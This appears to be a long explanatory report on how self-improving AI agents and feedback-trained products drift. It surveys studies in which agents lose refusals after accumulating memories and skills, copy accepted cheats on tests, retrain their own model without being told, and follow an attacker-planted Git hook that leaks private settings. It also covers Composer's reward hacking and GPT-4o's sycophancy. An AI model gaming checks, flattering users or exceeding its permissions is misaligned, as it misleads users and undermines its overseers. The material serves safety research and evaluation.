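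Models can be trained to use their memory better. Engram gave models a fixed set of good notes and used reinforcement learning to train them to use it well. Accuracy rose by 7 to 20 percentage points, and the benefit lasted when the notes changed. Lorica reports an even larger gain from updating weights. A small model's success rate on puzzles it hadn't seen rose from about 18% to 62%, with guidance from a stronger model and two users sharing one learner. Part of this gain came from learning to operate the agent software, so the model's general ability to solve puzzles may have improved by less.

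Whether an agent improves with practice depends partly on how frequent and accurate its feedback is. The shop's agent could learn a lot about late parcels, because hundreds come up every month and the carrier's records show whether it read the dates correctly. It could learn much less about improper refunds, because the manager's monthly check of 50 cases finds so few that an agent revising its refund notes after each check would mostly be responding to chance.

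## Does safe behaviour survive the improvement?

An agent can get better at its job while getting worse at refusing harmful requests. Researchers usually check for this by running the same safety test on an agent before and after it learns. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested four ways an agent can change: retraining its weights, saving memories, making tools and rearranging its workflow. It found harmful changes in all four, though the evidence is better for some than for others.

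### A coding agent that stopped refusing

The researchers had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model, work on real software problems for three rounds and save summaries of its strategies as memories. Before and after, they asked it to write malicious software. The agent refused 99.4% of these requests at first and 54.4% with its memories loaded. The share for which it produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The remaining quarter of the requests made with memories loaded presumably led to attempts that didn't work or weren't dangerous.

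The model's weights hadn't changed, so catastrophic forgetting can't explain the drop. A more mundane explanation is that any long addition to a model's input might distract it from its safety training. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. They let agents built on seven models gather experience from harmless web and household tasks, then gave them harmful instructions from three benchmarks. With memories of those tasks, every model carried out more of the harmful instructions on every benchmark. On one set of browser tasks, GPT-4o's rate rose from 37% to 50% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 17% to 23%. Claude's rise alone could be chance, but it is hard to attribute increases in all 21 comparisons to chance.

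A second experiment replaced the memories with extra detail in the agent's standing instructions, keeping the input the same length. GPT-4o then carried out 38% of the harmful browser tasks, compared with 51% when it had its memories. So the content of the memories caused most of the damage, even though they all came from harmless work.

Zhao and colleagues examined cases where memories had turned a safe outcome into an unsafe one. Most involved notes on how to get things done. A note about opening a cupboard and putting something inside is harmless in itself, but it also gives an agent some of the steps for hiding something dangerous there. An agent that does only harmless work collects many notes on how to finish tasks but none on when to refuse them. Loading more notes at a time made the agents even less safe.

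In some of the cases, the notes had only helped the agent format its commands correctly, so harmful tasks it used to bungle now worked. This explained 39% of the cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the household tests. These cases are less worrying than they look, because part of the measured loss of safety is a gain in skill. An agent that fails to do harm only because it formats its commands badly was never safe in a useful sense.

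*TAME* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) ran a wider test and found more mixed results. Agents worked through harmless problems in science, maths, coding and tool use, with no feedback except whether each final answer was right. After each stage, the researchers froze the agent's memory and scored its trustworthiness, combining safety, robustness, truthfulness, privacy and fairness where these applied. They tried three existing memory methods with two models, Qwen3-32B and GPT-5.2. The score fell in 18 of the 24 combinations of method, model and subject, including all six in maths.

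The size of the change varied a lot. With a method called ReasoningBank, the average drop was 4.2 percentage points, but more than half of the total drop came from GPT-5.2's tool use, where the score fell from 75.8% to 58.1%. Four of the other drops were 1.5 points or less. With another method, GPT-5.2's score in science rose from 71.4% to 78.2%. Harmless practice therefore tends to make agents somewhat less trustworthy, but a developer would have to test a particular agent to know whether it had become more or less trustworthy.

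### When past success misleads

Refusal tests use plainly harmful requests. The shop's agent has a harder problem, because a refund is only sometimes right. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases of this kind in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave an agent an invented history of actions and feedback, then a new request for which the action with the best record was a bad choice. In one medical case, an agent whose history favoured reassurance told a user with a gunshot wound to take deep breaths.

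Shao and colleagues ran the cases on seven leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On average, the models gave an unsafe answer in 71.8% of cases. None did so without the history, so the history must have been responsible. But the researchers wrote these histories to be misleading, so the figure doesn't measure how often a shop's agent would be misled by its own notes.

The researchers also let an agent built on Qwen2.5-72B build up its own history over 100 rounds of simulated customer service, and gave it ten test requests every ten rounds. Its answers stayed about as safe as at the start until round 60, when they suddenly got much worse. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds bring high ratings. That single refund was enough to cause the change, and tests during the first 50 rounds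 showed no sign that it was coming. Ten requests are a small test, but the failure closely resembles the one at the imaginary shop.

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models for this sort of mistake, without an attacker or an invented history. The agents acted as personal assistants to a fictional user, with access to 89 files, including email, health records and finances. Each agent first did a series of ordinary chores. Feedback pushed it to be faster or more thorough, and it could respond by rewriting its instructions, memory rules or tools. It then faced tasks where the new habit might do harm. For example, an assistant that has learned to put every detail into a travel plan might send a medical appointment to the user's employer. One agent wrote a tool that hid sensitive details only on request, when it should have hidden them by default.

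In the final set of 720 tests, the agents that had learned failed 316 (43.9%), while matching frozen agents, which hadn't learned, failed none. This contrast is misleading on its own because Das and colleagues selected for it. A program rewrote each test up to five times in search of a version that the learning agent failed and the frozen agent passed. Across all the versions it tried, the learning agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and the frozen agents failed 833 (24%). Even these versions are skewed towards failure, since each rewrite was part of the same search.

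The full set also includes 242 attempts in which only the frozen agent failed, compared with 514 in which only the learning agent did. Some of the failures in each group must be due to chance, because agents vary from run to run, but learning probably prevented some failures as well as causing others. Learning also made the agents more useful. In the final set, the learning agents completed 47% of the tasks and the frozen agents completed 36%.

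### Retraining, tools and workflows

The imaginary assistant CodeBot lost its caution because users kept pushing it. Retraining can have a similar effect without any users. Shao and colleagues had two small models train themselves for 200 steps by inventing coding problems and solving them, and tested them with harmful requests every ten steps. The share of safe answers fell gradually throughout, without a sudden collapse like the refund agent's, even though the training material contained nothing explicitly harmful.

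A third model learned to operate a computer by practising on tasks it had previously failed. After training, it carried out harmful instructions it used to refuse and stopped avoiding phishing websites.

To test how safely agents reuse tools they have written, Shao and colleagues wrote 25 pairs of similar tasks. In one pair, the agent first had to unpack an archive file into a folder, and could write a tool to do it. It then had to unpack a second archive, which might contain a file path designed to reach outside the folder and tamper with the system. Across eight models, the agent handled the second task in a pair unsafely 65.5% of the time. In about half of these failures the saved tool had a security flaw, and in the rest the tool was sound but the agent left out a check when using it.

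This is weaker evidence about learning than the memory results, because there is no matching figure for agents that write fresh code for every task, and language models often write insecure code anyway. The experiment does show how one careless decision in a saved tool can affect many later tasks, including tasks where it matters more. In a separate example, an agent wrote a tool to remove names and phone numbers from customer data, then used it on medical data. The tool left in ages and postcodes, which someone might use to identify the patients.

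In the workflow experiment, an automatic method spent 20 rounds rearranging a coding agent's workflow to raise its score on programming problems. The best arrangement produced three answers independently and chose among them. When asked for malicious software, the original agent refused 36.3% of the time and the new one refused 5.6% of the time. The rate of harmful output rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

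The model itself may be just as likely to refuse as before. If each of the three answers independently has a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, and the agent refuses only when all three are refusals, it will refuse 0.363³, or 4.8%, of the time, which is close to the measured figure. Shao and colleagues also found that the choosing step favoured more detailed answers, and detailed malware is usually more dangerous than vague malware. A reviewer reading the new workflow would have seen three attempts and a vote, and probably would have approved it.

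### Skills learned from an attacker

Most of the learning so far came from harmless work. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked in *Practice Makes Unsafe* what happens when some of it comes from an attacker. In one of their examples, a user asks a coding agent to add a Git hook, a small script that runs automatically when a programmer saves or shares code. This hook sends the project's private settings to an outside address, and the user tells the agent to save the hook as the team's standard. Much later, someone asks for the standard hooks on a new copy of the project, and the agent installs the same script.

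The test has 525 tasks, arranged in 25 sequences of 21. In each sequence, the agent alternates between three tasks written by an attacker and three related but harmless ones, until it has done nine of each. It can update its skill library after every three tasks. The test then wipes everything except the library and gives the agent three harmless tasks in a new session. Any harm it does there that it wouldn't have done without the library must come from a saved skill.

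The study tested 21 combinations of agent software and skill-learning method. The software included Claude Code and Codex, but every agent ran on the same model, MiniMax-M2.7, so the results aren't about Anthropic's or OpenAI's models.

For a skill to do harm later, the agent has to write an unsafe procedure into it, retrieve the skill for a new task and follow it. All 21 combinations wrote unsafe skills, 19 retrieved at least one in the new session, and 15 did harm there (14 according to a second AI judge). In the worst combination, the agent did harm in 30.7% of the new session's tasks. Another combination wrote very general unsafe skills but never retrieved them, so they had no effect. The number of unsafe skills in a library is therefore a poor guide to how much harm the library will cause.

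Mao and colleagues then swapped the attacker's tasks for harmless ones. Average harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%, while the agents completed about as many of its tasks as before. Zhao and colleagues found that agents were more willing to carry out a harmful request after harmless practice. The two results are compatible because the requests in Mao and colleagues' new session were harmless too.

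A few malicious tasks were enough to plant a bad skill. In two of the combinations, harm in the new session rose from 16.0% with no malicious tasks to 35.3% after the first three, and only to 41.3% after all nine. These two were already unusually risky, so the exact figures may not apply to the others. Mixing harmless tasks into the same update made almost no difference. The unsafe step stayed in the skill while the agent improved the rest of it.

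The agents were also easy targets, since even without any skills they did what the attacker asked in 44% to 65% of the malicious tasks. An agent that refused those tasks would have had no harmful success to save. The experiment is therefore most informative about agents that already comply with a good share of harmful requests, and about the harm that one such lapse can lead to later.

### Agents that nobody designed to learn

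An agent's work can also change its behaviour even when nobody has built a way for it to learn. In Vaid's experiments, the agents that copied cheating had only a shared record, which was meant to help them build on one another's work.

In new teams with an empty record, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to a sentence in their instructions saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When agents working alone saw the sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members whose instructions left it out. A single accepted cheat in the record raised cheating from 44% to 96% in GPT-5.6 Luna and from 9% to 86% in the older GPT-4.1.

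Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which every agent could see the latest code of six neighbours. Each network had one planted cheater. Cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds, but on a second problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Cheating carried over more when the same agent moved to a new problem in the same conversation. In that case, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that hadn't seen one. The habit seems to last mainly while the agent can still see where it came from, so a company could limit it by starting fresh sessions often.

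Something similar may have happened outside the laboratory. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an incident in which an OpenAI agent used exploits that other agents had suggested. Bad behaviour in that incident seems to have spread through a large group of agents via a message board. It is unclear how strongly the behaviour spread. The agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the board may mostly have encouraged agents that were misbehaving anyway.

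An agent may retrain itself without being told to. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026, describes a coding agent assigned to maintain an application that ran on the same open model as the agent. When the researchers told the agent that users were getting wrong answers, it traced the problem to the model, retrained it and deployed the new version. That version would then run the application and all future copies of the agent.

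The agent had access to the weights, the training tools and the means of releasing a new model, and the researchers had asked only for a result. Agents proposed retraining less often when they could see a clear way to fix the application itself, and those that tried to replace the model didn't always succeed. In further experiments, retraining by an agent removed a learned refusal from a model and made a model memorise sensitive information that it could later repeat. Irregular recommends separate controls on whether an agent may change a model and on who approves the result. The simplest protection is to keep the weights out of the agent's reach, as they already are for a business that rents a model from a company like Anthropic.

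### How well the repairs worked

The easiest repair is to add a sentence to the agent's instructions. Shao and colleagues told their agents to treat memories as "for reference only" and to decide for themselves. The coding agent's refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. In the 40 invented cases, unsafe answers fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. A similar sentence in the workflow's choosing step reduced harmful output only from 83.1% to 77.5%.

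Warnings worked better against a specific danger. When the researchers hid malicious code in popular software projects and asked agents to turn the projects into tools, the most cautious model refused only 7.3% of the time. After they told it to check whether each project was safe, it refused 69.0% of the time, but it still turned nearly a third of the malicious projects into tools.

Restoring safety after retraining was harder. A short round of safety training raised one self-trained model's share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before self-training. This suggests that ending every update with a little character training may not be enough, though it was one light attempt on one small model.

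Another approach is to add records of refusals to the agent's memory. When Zhao and colleagues did this, it largely stopped the rise in harmful behaviour, but the agents also began to refuse harmless requests. The shop's agent would grant fewer improper refunds but wrongly turn away more customers.

Cheng and colleagues built their own memory system, also called TAME, which attaches a warning to each saved lesson and tracks how much the lesson helps. Across the same two models and four subjects, its trustworthiness score fell by about one point on average, compared with 4.2 points for ReasoningBank. The warnings may not be the reason for the smaller drop, because when the researchers removed both features from the GPT-5.2 agent in science, its final score fell only from 80.7% to 80.2%.

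The most thorough repair is SafeEvolve, from Mao and colleagues. When an agent proposes a new skill, a separate model rates its risk and marks the unsafe passages. Another model may then delete or narrow those passages but can't add anything. Later, the system favours skills that have been useful and carry little risk, and it retires any that are repeatedly associated with harmful outcomes. A variant, SafeEvolve-UP, accepts a repaired skill only if the agent can still do a few harmless test tasks with it.

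The table compares these with other protections on one type of agent, using two skill-learning methods. Each row covers 150 harmless tasks in new sessions.

| Protection | Tasks with harm | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| SafeEvolve | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 5.3% | 52.0% |
| SecureClaw, which checks the agent's set-up against fixed rules | 4.7% | 60.0% |
| ClawKeeper, which adds safety skills and a separate watcher | 7.3% | 59.3% |
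| SafeEvolve's controls, judging only usefulness | 8.0% | 72.0% |

SafeEvolve had the least harm, but its agent completed 19 fewer of the 150 tasks than the agent with no protection. SafeEvolve-UP recovered most of that loss. SecureClaw looks at least as good as SafeEvolve on these two measures, since it had only one more harmful task and its agent completed 29 more tasks. SafeEvolve's clearer advantage is that its agents retrieved unsafe skills from the library less often, in 8.7% of tasks compared with 24.7% under SecureClaw and 35.3% with no protection. This would matter if the shop later switched to a model that followed its skills more faithfully.

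Surprisingly, the controls in the last row, which screened skills only for usefulness, removed well over half of the harm and left the agent more useful than it was under any other arrangement. Throwing out poor skills seems to be a good idea even for a team that isn't thinking about safety.

None of these protections did much to stop agents from carrying out harmful requests. Unprotected agents completed 70.4% of the attacker's tasks, and agents with any one of the protections in the table still completed at least 66%. The protections limit how far a bad episode spreads, but the agent needs some other way to refuse harmful requests.

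Developers can also catch bad behaviour as it happens. Das and colleagues trained a monitor to read the written reasoning of agents built on the Kimi K2.5 model before the agents acted. It caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly stopped 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about nine in ten harmful outputs when the bad habit was in the agent's instructions or memory, but only 55% when it was in a tool or skill. An agent's reasoning can look sensible even when the tool it calls is flawed. For tools, a developer would do better to check the code before the agent saves it, and then check the tool's output.

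### How much of this applies to products

The memory and skill experiments are the most relevant to today's products, few of which retrain their weights in use. The self-training results are less relevant. The two models that Shao and colleagues trained for 200 steps were small "base" models, which their developer hadn't yet trained to act as assistants. They had much less caution to lose than a finished product does, and they practised on puzzles they had invented. Composer, which learns from real users, might lose caution more slowly or more quickly, and we can't tell which from these experiments.

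The choice of model matters. In the final tests by Das and colleagues, agents built on Kimi K2.5 failed 61% of the time, those on Grok 4.3 41%, and those on GPT-5.6 Luna 30%. But a model that does well in one experiment may do badly in another. GPT-5.6 Luna, the best of the three, copied an accepted cheat almost every time in Vaid's experiment. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied one, yet Vaid cites another group's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. A buyer therefore can't assume that any one company's models are immune.

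The percentages also come from tests full of requests designed to provoke unsafe behaviour, while most real requests are harmless. Suppose one request in 1,000 is for malicious software. In a million requests, an agent that complies with 0.6% of those would do so about six times, and one that complies with 20.6% about 206 times. That increase is serious for a company with a hundred million requests a month, but a small firm whose staff are the only users might never see a case. The refund agent's mistake is different because ordinary customers give it an opportunity to make that mistake every day.

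Products usually have defences that these agents lacked, such as the shop's £50 cap on refunds. But a spending cap wouldn't stop an assistant from leaking a medical appointment, and the assistant can't do its job if its email is blocked.

Real use also lasts much longer than any of these experiments. Zhao and colleagues ran some of their agents for more than 800 steps, and the agents were still becoming less safe at the end. The shop's agent handles that many cases in under three days. Longer use gives people more time to notice and delete a bad note, but it also gives an agent more chances to have one unlucky success like the refund at around round 55. When the shop repeats its January test on the June agent, it should add cases where the agent's most successful habit is the wrong thing to do.

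## What systems have learned from users and markets

The simulated refund agent went wrong after one customer gave a high rating to an unreasonable refund. Companies have trained real products on similar signals, such as ratings, clicks and profits. The products usually learned to score better. Whether they also served people better depended on how closely the signal matched what people needed, and on whether anyone noticed when it didn't.

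### Hostile users

In March 2016, Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*, Tay's website said that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets". Trolls quickly got it to post racist and sexist abuse, and Microsoft took it offline within 24 hours and apologised. Tay learned from whatever people said to it and had no good way to distinguish friendly users from people trying to cause a scandal. Some of the worst tweets probably involved no learning, because users could tell Tay to repeat their words. The problem was easy to notice because Tay's posts were public.

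Meta released the chatbot BlenderBot 3 in August 2022 so that it could improve by talking to the public. Within days it had shown signs of antisemitism and seemed unsure whether Joe Biden was president, according to Hearing (2022), *Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot*. Users hadn't taught it these replies. A footnote in Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022), *BlenderBot 3*, explains that Meta would retrain the model in large batches and would not update it during conversations, so the offensive replies came from the model as released. Meta kept the demo running, and Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022) reported that users had flagged 0.11% of the replies as inappropriate.

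Training in batches gave Meta time to filter out hostile feedback. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) tested ways to do this. In its main test, users labelled messages as safe or unsafe, and a program learned from the labels. Half the users were honest, and half were trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time. A program trained on all the labels got 31% of a clean test wrong.

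The researchers looked for trolls by repeatedly training a model on part of the data and checking its predictions against the labels in the rest. Removing each label that disagreed with the predictions cut the error rate to 19%. The rate fell to 12% when they also removed everything from users whose labels disagreed too often, because trolls tend to misbehave more than once. Removing exactly the trolls' messages, which is possible only in an experiment, would have cut it to 8%.

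The filters failed against "gaslight trolls", who submitted only unsafe messages, worded to be hard to recognise, and marked them all as safe. Without a filter, the error rate was 21%. Five of the six filtering methods raised it to 28–38%, and the sixth made no difference.

Ordinary customers could cause a similar problem unintentionally. Nearly all customers who receive improper refunds would leave good ratings, and a filter for unusual users would probably not remove those ratings.

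Meta later trained a new version, BlenderBot 3x, on conversations from the demo (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023, *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*). The researchers had more than 353,000 conversations, about 30% of them adversarial or toxic. Even sincere feedback was unreliable. Paid reviewers judged that 46% of the replies users had flagged as inappropriate were good. A model trained on about 94,000 thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions told good replies from bad ones 80.7% of the time, while one trained on about 23,000 judgements by paid reviewers was right 88.8% of the time. Paid reviewers also decided the correct answers for this test, which probably favoured the second model, but that model had only a quarter as many training examples.

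The researchers used both kinds of feedback to train the chatbot to give good replies and avoid bad ones. People judged 94.4% of its replies good, up from 85.3%.

Safety did not improve along with quality. In experiments on a smaller version of the model, training on feedback raised the automatic quality score from 83.3% to 90.4%, but the share of safe replies in the most hostile conversations fell from 64.2% to 59.8%. The researchers then trained the model separately to change the subject when a conversation became unsafe. When they used a single stock reply, the quality score fell to 39.7%. When they varied the reply by topic and included examples of when not to use it, the model gave safe replies 99.6% of the time in the most hostile conversations, and its quality score stayed at 90.4%.

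BlenderBot 3x improved through use, but the improvement relied on paid reviewers, filtered feedback and separate safety training, and users' reactions alone would have achieved much less.

### What a heart measures

Meta has since tested training a popular assistant on its users' approval. Meta AI users can put a heart on a reply, though they do so for only about one in 1,000. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model to predict which replies would get hearts. They then trained three versions of the assistant that differed only in how much weight they gave the predicted hearts, alongside separate scores for helpfulness and safety. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

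| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase means about 1,280 hearts per million replies instead of 1,000. The safety score also fell in both versions trained on hearts.

People often leave a heart as they end a pleasant conversation, so a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to get one. The assistant learned this pattern, and the version trained with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to someone who was still typing. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Their tone became more cheerful, and the number of hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

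The model that predicted hearts also tended to give low scores to proper refusals, the same bias that gradually weakened the imaginary CodeBot's refusals. Han and colleagues tried to filter out the examples that caused the bias, but this helped only slightly, so they relied on the separate safety score to counteract it.

Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, the predictor's scores closely tracked the change in hearts from real users, with a correlation of 0.95. Meta could use it to block releases likely to get fewer hearts. But Han and colleagues warn that the predictor mainly captures a positive tone, and that a company should combine it with checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

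### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

In April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the flattery to changes made in that update. During training, several reward signals score the model's replies on qualities such as correctness, safety and helpfulness. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed how the model used memory and newer data.

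Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. As an invented example, suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' ratings give them 5 and 9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the honest reply scores higher, 7.4 to 6.6. If its share drops to 60%, the flattering reply scores higher, 7.2 to 6.8, and training starts to favour flattery.

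The new model complimented users and, according to OpenAI, also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI had checked the update in four ways before release. Standard tests of skills and behaviour generally looked good. Safety tests mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, whereas flattery mainly affects sincere ones. In an A/B test, which compares the reactions of users given the new version with those of users on the old one, people seemed to like the new model. Expert staff also talked to it at length, and some said it felt slightly off. No test required for release measured flattery. OpenAI decided that the positive results outweighed the experts' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

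Accounts differ on what the experts said. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly raised flattery during hands-on testing and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. A New York Times investigation, summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, found that the team responsible for the model's behaviour had called this version too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. Management reportedly approved it because users in the A/B test came back more often. In both accounts, people noticed something that did not show up in the measurements.

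A larger A/B test would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the update. The test used many of the same measurements as the training, including thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If training teaches a model to get good ratings by flattering people, a test based on ratings will count the flattery as an improvement. A pre-release test can catch this kind of reward hacking only if it measures something that the training doesn't reward.

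OpenAI corrected the problem quickly. It began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, early use had shown that something was wrong, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at the time at 500 million people a week, so even a few days exposed many people to the update.

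It is hard to say how much harm the update did. The New York Times identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalised and three died. The April update can't account for all of these cases. The Star's reprint of the Times article, *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), describes puzzling emails that OpenAI's leaders received in March from people who felt that the chatbot understood them as no person ever had. In April OpenAI restored the March version, which according to The Decoder also had problems with flattery.

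Users quickly noticed a sudden increase in flattery, but a milder form of it lasted much longer. Tests of single replies may also miss this milder form. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) imagine someone who repeatedly asks a chatbot whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each sympathetic answer might be acceptable, but after months of them the person finds it harder to consider any other explanation. They present this as a possibility to investigate and don't claim that it is common.

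OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good. These changes address the failure directly. OpenAI had first blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That might not help much, because how often people return is already a longer-term measure than a thumbs-up, and the flattering version reportedly did well on it.

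OpenAI also has commercial reasons to keep its chatbot agreeable. The Decoder reports that OpenAI brought back a warmer tone in October 2025 because users missed it, and that the head of ChatGPT wanted to increase daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Some of those users may just enjoy a friendly assistant, but ratings and return visits won't distinguish them from the users that the assistant harms.

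### Composer's five-hour cycle

Cursor's Composer model has a better learning signal than ChatGPT did, because programmers can often tell whether code works. Jackson and colleagues describe each round of retraining as follows:

1. Software in the user's code editor records how people respond to what Composer does.
2. Cursor collects billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, from these sessions and turns the responses into scores.
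3. It calculates how to adjust all the model's weights in light of the scores, and changes them.
4. It runs the new version through a set of tests, including its own CursorBench, to check for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, the new version goes live.

The whole round takes about five hours. Speed matters because the scores are most useful for training the version that was scored. Training on older sessions would mean correcting behaviour that might already have changed, and would be more likely to reinforce a habit past the point where it helps. Cursor uses live sessions because it can simulate a programmer's computer fairly well but can't simulate the programmer as well.

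Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test. Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less often, and delays fell by 10.3%. Apart from the gain in speed, these improvements are modest, and Jackson and colleagues give neither the starting rates nor the margins of error. If 10% of users had been sending dissatisfied messages and the 3.13% is a relative change, about 9.7% would do so afterwards. Small gains could add up over many rounds, but only if later rounds produced new ones.

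Composer also learned the two tricks described earlier, making broken tool calls on tasks where it was likely to fail and asking questions to put off risky edits. Asking a question is often the right thing to do, which made the second trick harder to recognise. Because of a quirk in the scoring, Composer could always score better by asking more questions. Without intervention, it would have made fewer and fewer edits.

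The share of edits that users keep might have improved while this was happening. Suppose Composer gets 80 easy requests and 20 risky ones. Users keep 90% of the easy edits and 50% of the risky ones, so they keep 82 of 100 edits. If Composer instead answers every risky request with a question, they keep 72 of 80, or 90%. The share rises by eight points, but users have ten fewer working edits. Cursor noticed the problem because it was also monitoring how often Composer made edits.

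Jackson and colleagues accept that live training makes reward hacking a bigger risk, since the model can exploit any weakness in how Cursor collects and scores its data. But they argue that it also has an advantage over simulated training, where a model that cheats simply gets a higher score. Real users, they say, are trying to get something done and won't put up with cheating. Each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report" that Cursor can use to fix its training.

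This is a good argument about tricks that annoy users. A broken tool call leaves the work undone, and a user who asked for an edit and got a fourth question instead will complain.

But a trick becomes a bug report only if someone notices it. Jackson and colleagues are right that a higher score means a better model by definition if the reward truly captures what users want, but whether it does is in doubt. ChatGPT's flattery raised its ratings, so users' reactions initially hid the problem. The equivalent in programming would be code that works when the user tries it but contains a security hole. The user keeps the edit without complaint, and training makes similar code more likely.

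Jackson and colleagues say that Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but a security hole might not be discovered for a year. Even a problem noticed after a week could have influenced more than 30 versions by then. As Composer takes on longer tasks, Cursor expects less frequent but clearer feedback, because users will judge a finished piece of work. That feedback could help catch faults that appear only when the parts of a program run together.

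Developers can also discover a model's tricks without real users. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes two that a later model found in simulated training, where some exercises required it to rebuild a deleted feature of a program. In one case, the model worked out part of the deleted code from leftover data from another tool. In another, it reconstructed code from a compiled file, the version of a program that a computer runs. Cursor found both tricks with automated agents that monitored the training. So careful monitoring may matter more than whether the training is live. A company that relied only on users' complaints would miss the failures that didn't bother them.

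### What people click on and what they want

Social networks usually choose posts by predicted engagement, meaning how likely people are to click on, share or like them. But people often engage with posts they would rather not have seen, whereas programmers at least have a reason to remove bad code.

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared the tweets chosen by Twitter's engagement-based ranking with those in a feed that showed the newest first, and asked users about them. The engagement ranking showed people more tweets that were emotional and hostile to the other political side. Users said such tweets made them feel worse about that side. They also didn't prefer the political tweets the ranking chose for them, according to Milli and colleagues' essay on the study.

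Economists call what people choose their revealed preferences and what they say they want their stated preferences. A company can defend learning from engagement by arguing that actions show what people want more accurately than survey answers do. Sometimes it will be right, since many people say they want long articles about foreign policy and never open one. But an angry click may show only that a post was hard to ignore. Clicks also depend on what the system has already shown someone, so a system that learns from them may be learning partly from its own influence. Li, Jiang and Liu point out that a feed can change people's interests, so repeated choices don't necessarily show a fixed preference that existed beforehand.

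Ranking tweets by users' stated preferences would also have problems. When Milli and colleagues explored this, the feed contained less anger and hostility, but it might have reinforced echo chambers, in which people see mostly their own side. People may sincerely say they want to see less of their opponents, even if a democracy needs them to hear from each other.

The ranking did well on engagement, so engagement figures alone wouldn't have revealed the problem. Milli and colleagues found it by asking users about something the figures didn't measure. The shop could likewise ask customers a month later whether the agent had treated them fairly, although people who had received improper refunds might still say yes.

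Northwestern University (2026) reports an experiment that compared a feed based on engagement, one that showed the newest posts first and one designed to reduce the influence of extreme users. The third feed gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post constantly, and more to constructive discussion. The researchers analysed about 20 million posts over two months and surveyed participants every week. They found that the third, more diverse feed reduced people's exposure to toxic content without reducing their enjoyment of the platform. A company would also want to know whether people spent as much time looking at advertisements.

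### When the owner benefits and the public pays

In the cases so far, the company had some reason to fix the problem, since bad service can drive users away. But a pricing program can do exactly what its owner wants and still harm the public.

German petrol stations began widely adopting AI pricing software around 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Clark and Ershov (2023) describe the makers' account of how it works. The software first trains on past prices, sales and costs. It then sets prices, records how much the station sells and uses the results to set the next prices, with the aim of raising profits. Many of these programs probably use reinforcement learning. The makers say most customers let the software run without human intervention.

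Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied what happened to the stations' margins, the difference between the retail and wholesale price. No public list showed which stations used the software, so they inferred this by looking for stations where at least two pricing habits changed abruptly within four weeks, such as how many times a day the price changed and how quickly it responded to a rival. About 30% of stations met this test, and most of the changes came in mid-2017. The later version of the study used a different set of habits and found about 20%.

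A station with a good manager might be more likely both to buy the software and to increase its margins without it. The researchers therefore predicted whether each station would adopt the software from the share of its brand's stations that had done so, because a brand's decision to support the software should have little to do with the manager of any one station.

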